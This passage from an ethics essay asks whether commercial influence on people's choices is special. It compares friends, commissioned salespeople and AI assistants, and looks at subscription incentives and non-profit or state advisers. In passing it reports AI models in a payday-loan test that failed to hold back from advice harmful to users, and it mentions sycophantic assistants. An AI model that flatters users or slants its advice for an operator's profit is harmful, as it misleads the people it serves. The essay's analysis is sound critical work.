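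Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth replied to this kind of view in 2018. They saw no meaningful conceptual distinction, and few practical differences, between financial and non-financial conflicts of interest. The two are also hard to separate. A surgeon who recommends an operation may believe in surgery, want a reputation for a new technique and earn a fee, and she may not know which of these influenced her. If rules cover only the fee, she can give it up and still be just as biased.

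Bero and Grundy have a good case about what institutions should regulate, because institutions can ban payments but not beliefs. But Wiersma and colleagues are right that the source of a bias doesn't determine how bad it is. When Mara decides how far to trust a friend's recommendation, she has no reason to ignore the friend's vanity just because no regulator could measure it.

Money may still produce a more uniform bias. If Mara's friends each praise the laptop they own, and they own different laptops, their biases differ and she can compare their advice. A commission gives every shop assistant in a chain the same reason to praise the same laptop. But political parties and religious movements can produce equally uniform advice without paying anyone. The uniformity of the bias is what matters here, and money is only one possible cause of it.

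### Six differences between friends, salespeople and AI systems

Someone who thinks commercial influence deserves special treatment could accept that everyone has interests and still point to other differences. In this table, the salesperson is the shop assistant on commission, and the AI system's operator also earns a commission.

| Feature | Friend | Salesperson | AI system | Is a problem here peculiar to commerce or AI? |
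|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains only if Mara does well | Partly | No | No | Most typical of commerce |
| Holds back from harming her | Usually | Sometimes | Depends on training | Partly peculiar to AI |
| Has a visible stake | Often not | Usually | Only if the operator discloses it | Neither |
| Has rivals for her attention | Yes | Yes | Fewer if she relies on it for everything | Neither |
| Can be held to account | By Mara herself | By the shop or a court | By a court, if anyone spots the fault | Neither |
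| Number of people one policy reaches | A few | A shop's customers | Possibly millions | Partly peculiar to AI |

A friend usually gains something when Mara does well, since he likes to see her happy and will hear her complaints if the laptop breaks. A commission is paid at the sale, before anyone knows whether the laptop suits her. Of the six features, this gap between the reward and the person's good comes closest to setting commerce apart. Yet a political canvasser also gets Mara's vote before she learns whether the policy helps her, and the drinking companion enjoys her company the night before her headache. Some commercial arrangements narrow the gap, as when a lawyer earns a fee only if her client wins.

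Being close to someone doesn't remove a person's stake in their decisions. California mostly exempts relatives from its presumption of undue influence, even though they gain as much from a will as anyone else does.

Most people dislike harming someone they know, and a friend who gives selfish advice may lose the friendship. A shop assistant may also hold back when he sees a customer counting her money. An AI system holds back only if something in its training leads it to, and the interested party can often choose how much restraint its AI adviser has. In the payday-loan test, Claude 4.5 Opus held back but the other models didn't, and an operator can choose one of those. A manager who wants unscrupulous salespeople, by contrast, has to find people willing to do the job, and some of them may complain to a newspaper.

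Commercial stakes may be easier to make visible than private ones. A regulator can require a firm to publish its commissions, but a friend rarely says that he wants Mara to confirm his good taste, and he may not realise it himself. Secrecy is therefore not unique to commerce or AI. Disclosure alone may also do little to correct the bias, as Egan's bonds show.

Mara can ask a second friend or visit another shop if she doubts the first. She hears fewer rival views if she asks one AI assistant about everything. But a child with a single teacher, or a member of a closed sect, may hear even fewer, so people can be cut off from rival views without commerce or AI. A general AI assistant is unusual mainly because it can advise on so many things. It may influence which laptop Mara buys, which novels she reads and how she invests her savings, while the person who sells her the laptop influences only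 the first.

A firm can be easier to hold accountable than a friend. Mara can't sue a friend for a bad tip, but a shop that lies about a battery may owe her a refund, and a saved conversation is better evidence than her memory of a chat over dinner. Noticing that something went wrong is harder, because a slanted conversation can look identical to an honest one, as in the headphones example. Mara can judge a friend by how years of earlier advice turned out, but she may have no such record for an assistant that the operator updated last week.

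A friend's advice reaches a few people and a shop's sales policy reaches its customers, but the operator of a popular assistant can change the advice millions of people receive by editing one instruction. If 1,000 friends each overpraise a different laptop, many of their mistakes cancel out and good laptops can still sell best, whereas if one assistant overpraises the same laptop to 1,000 people, the mistakes add up. Broadcasters and textbook writers also reach millions, but critics can see the same programme or book as everyone else. An assistant can apply one policy across millions of private conversations, each worded differently. Personalised advertising already combined some of this reach and privacy, and AI extends the combination to the advice itself.

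An assistant's reach matters more to a regulator than to Mara. Her laptop is no worse because a million other people heard the same recommendation, so reach alone doesn't justify a larger discount on her preference. An economist estimating the benefit of a million purchases has more reason to worry, because she can't assume that errors will cancel out. But reach also helps auditors, who can put the same question to one assistant thousands of times, which they couldn't do with a thousand friends.

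### When a firm profits from good advice

A firm's profit can also depend on serving the user well. If Mara pays for an assistant by subscription, the operator earns more the longer she stays, and she has reason to leave if the advice is bad. The operator therefore has reason to advise her well, even if it cares only about her payments.

Suppose the operator makes $100 a year in profit from each subscriber, and Mara will stay for three more years unless she discovers she was given bad advice. A laptop maker offers the operator $60 to recommend an unsuitable machine. By accepting, the operator risks $300 to gain $60, so it loses money on average if the chance that Mara finds out is more than 60/300, or 20%.

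She will probably find out if the battery dies at noon, but she is less likely to find out that another laptop, which the assistant never mentioned, would have lasted two years longer. And if the assistant has given her a taste for brushed metal, she may never see anything to complain about, because she enjoys the result. The prospect of renewal therefore protects her better against false beliefs about products than against changes in her tastes, and it helps most with faults she would have discovered for herself.

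A subscriber may also stay for reasons that have little to do with good advice. She may not want to lose years of saved conversations, or she may enjoy being flattered. An assistant can become sycophantic without any commercial motive, but the company can still profit from it when subscribers renew. The company can also earn other income from subscribers, as the advertisements in ChatGPT Go show.

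Still, a preference doesn't always deserve less weight because a firm profited from shaping it. Suppose Mara pays a monthly subscription for an assistant's advice about laptops, its operator takes no commissions, and she cancels if the laptops disappoint her. The operator's profit then resembles a piano teacher's fee. The assistant might be a better guide than a friend who wants to justify his own purchase.

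### Influence without a profit motive

An adviser with no profit motive can still have a stake in the advice. Imagine a charity that campaigns against electronic waste and offers a free assistant, without advertisements, that it has trained to recommend repairs. Mara already leans towards repairing things, and after a few conversations she decides to keep an old laptop whose keyboard hurts her wrists. If the assistant would have told her to repair it whether or not this was sensible, its advice is just as weak as advice to buy a new one from an assistant that earns commission.

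The charity's motive may matter more for the endorsement test. Mara might be glad to learn that a campaign against waste strengthened her resolution, because she shares its aim. But she might resent the charity if it had hidden its purpose from her. The fact that nobody made a profit doesn't matter in either case.

A government could have a larger stake than any shop. It could run an assistant that recommended domestic brands, or one that described the government's policies too favourably. The second example would fit Aytac and Rossi's argument about self-justifying power better than the example of Mara's laptop does.

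A state system could also do worse than a firm's on some of the six features. People may have to use it to file taxes or claim benefits, so they can't always switch to another system, and the officials who investigate complaints may work for the same government. Voters can remove a government, but that is a weaker safeguard if the government's assistant also influences how they vote.
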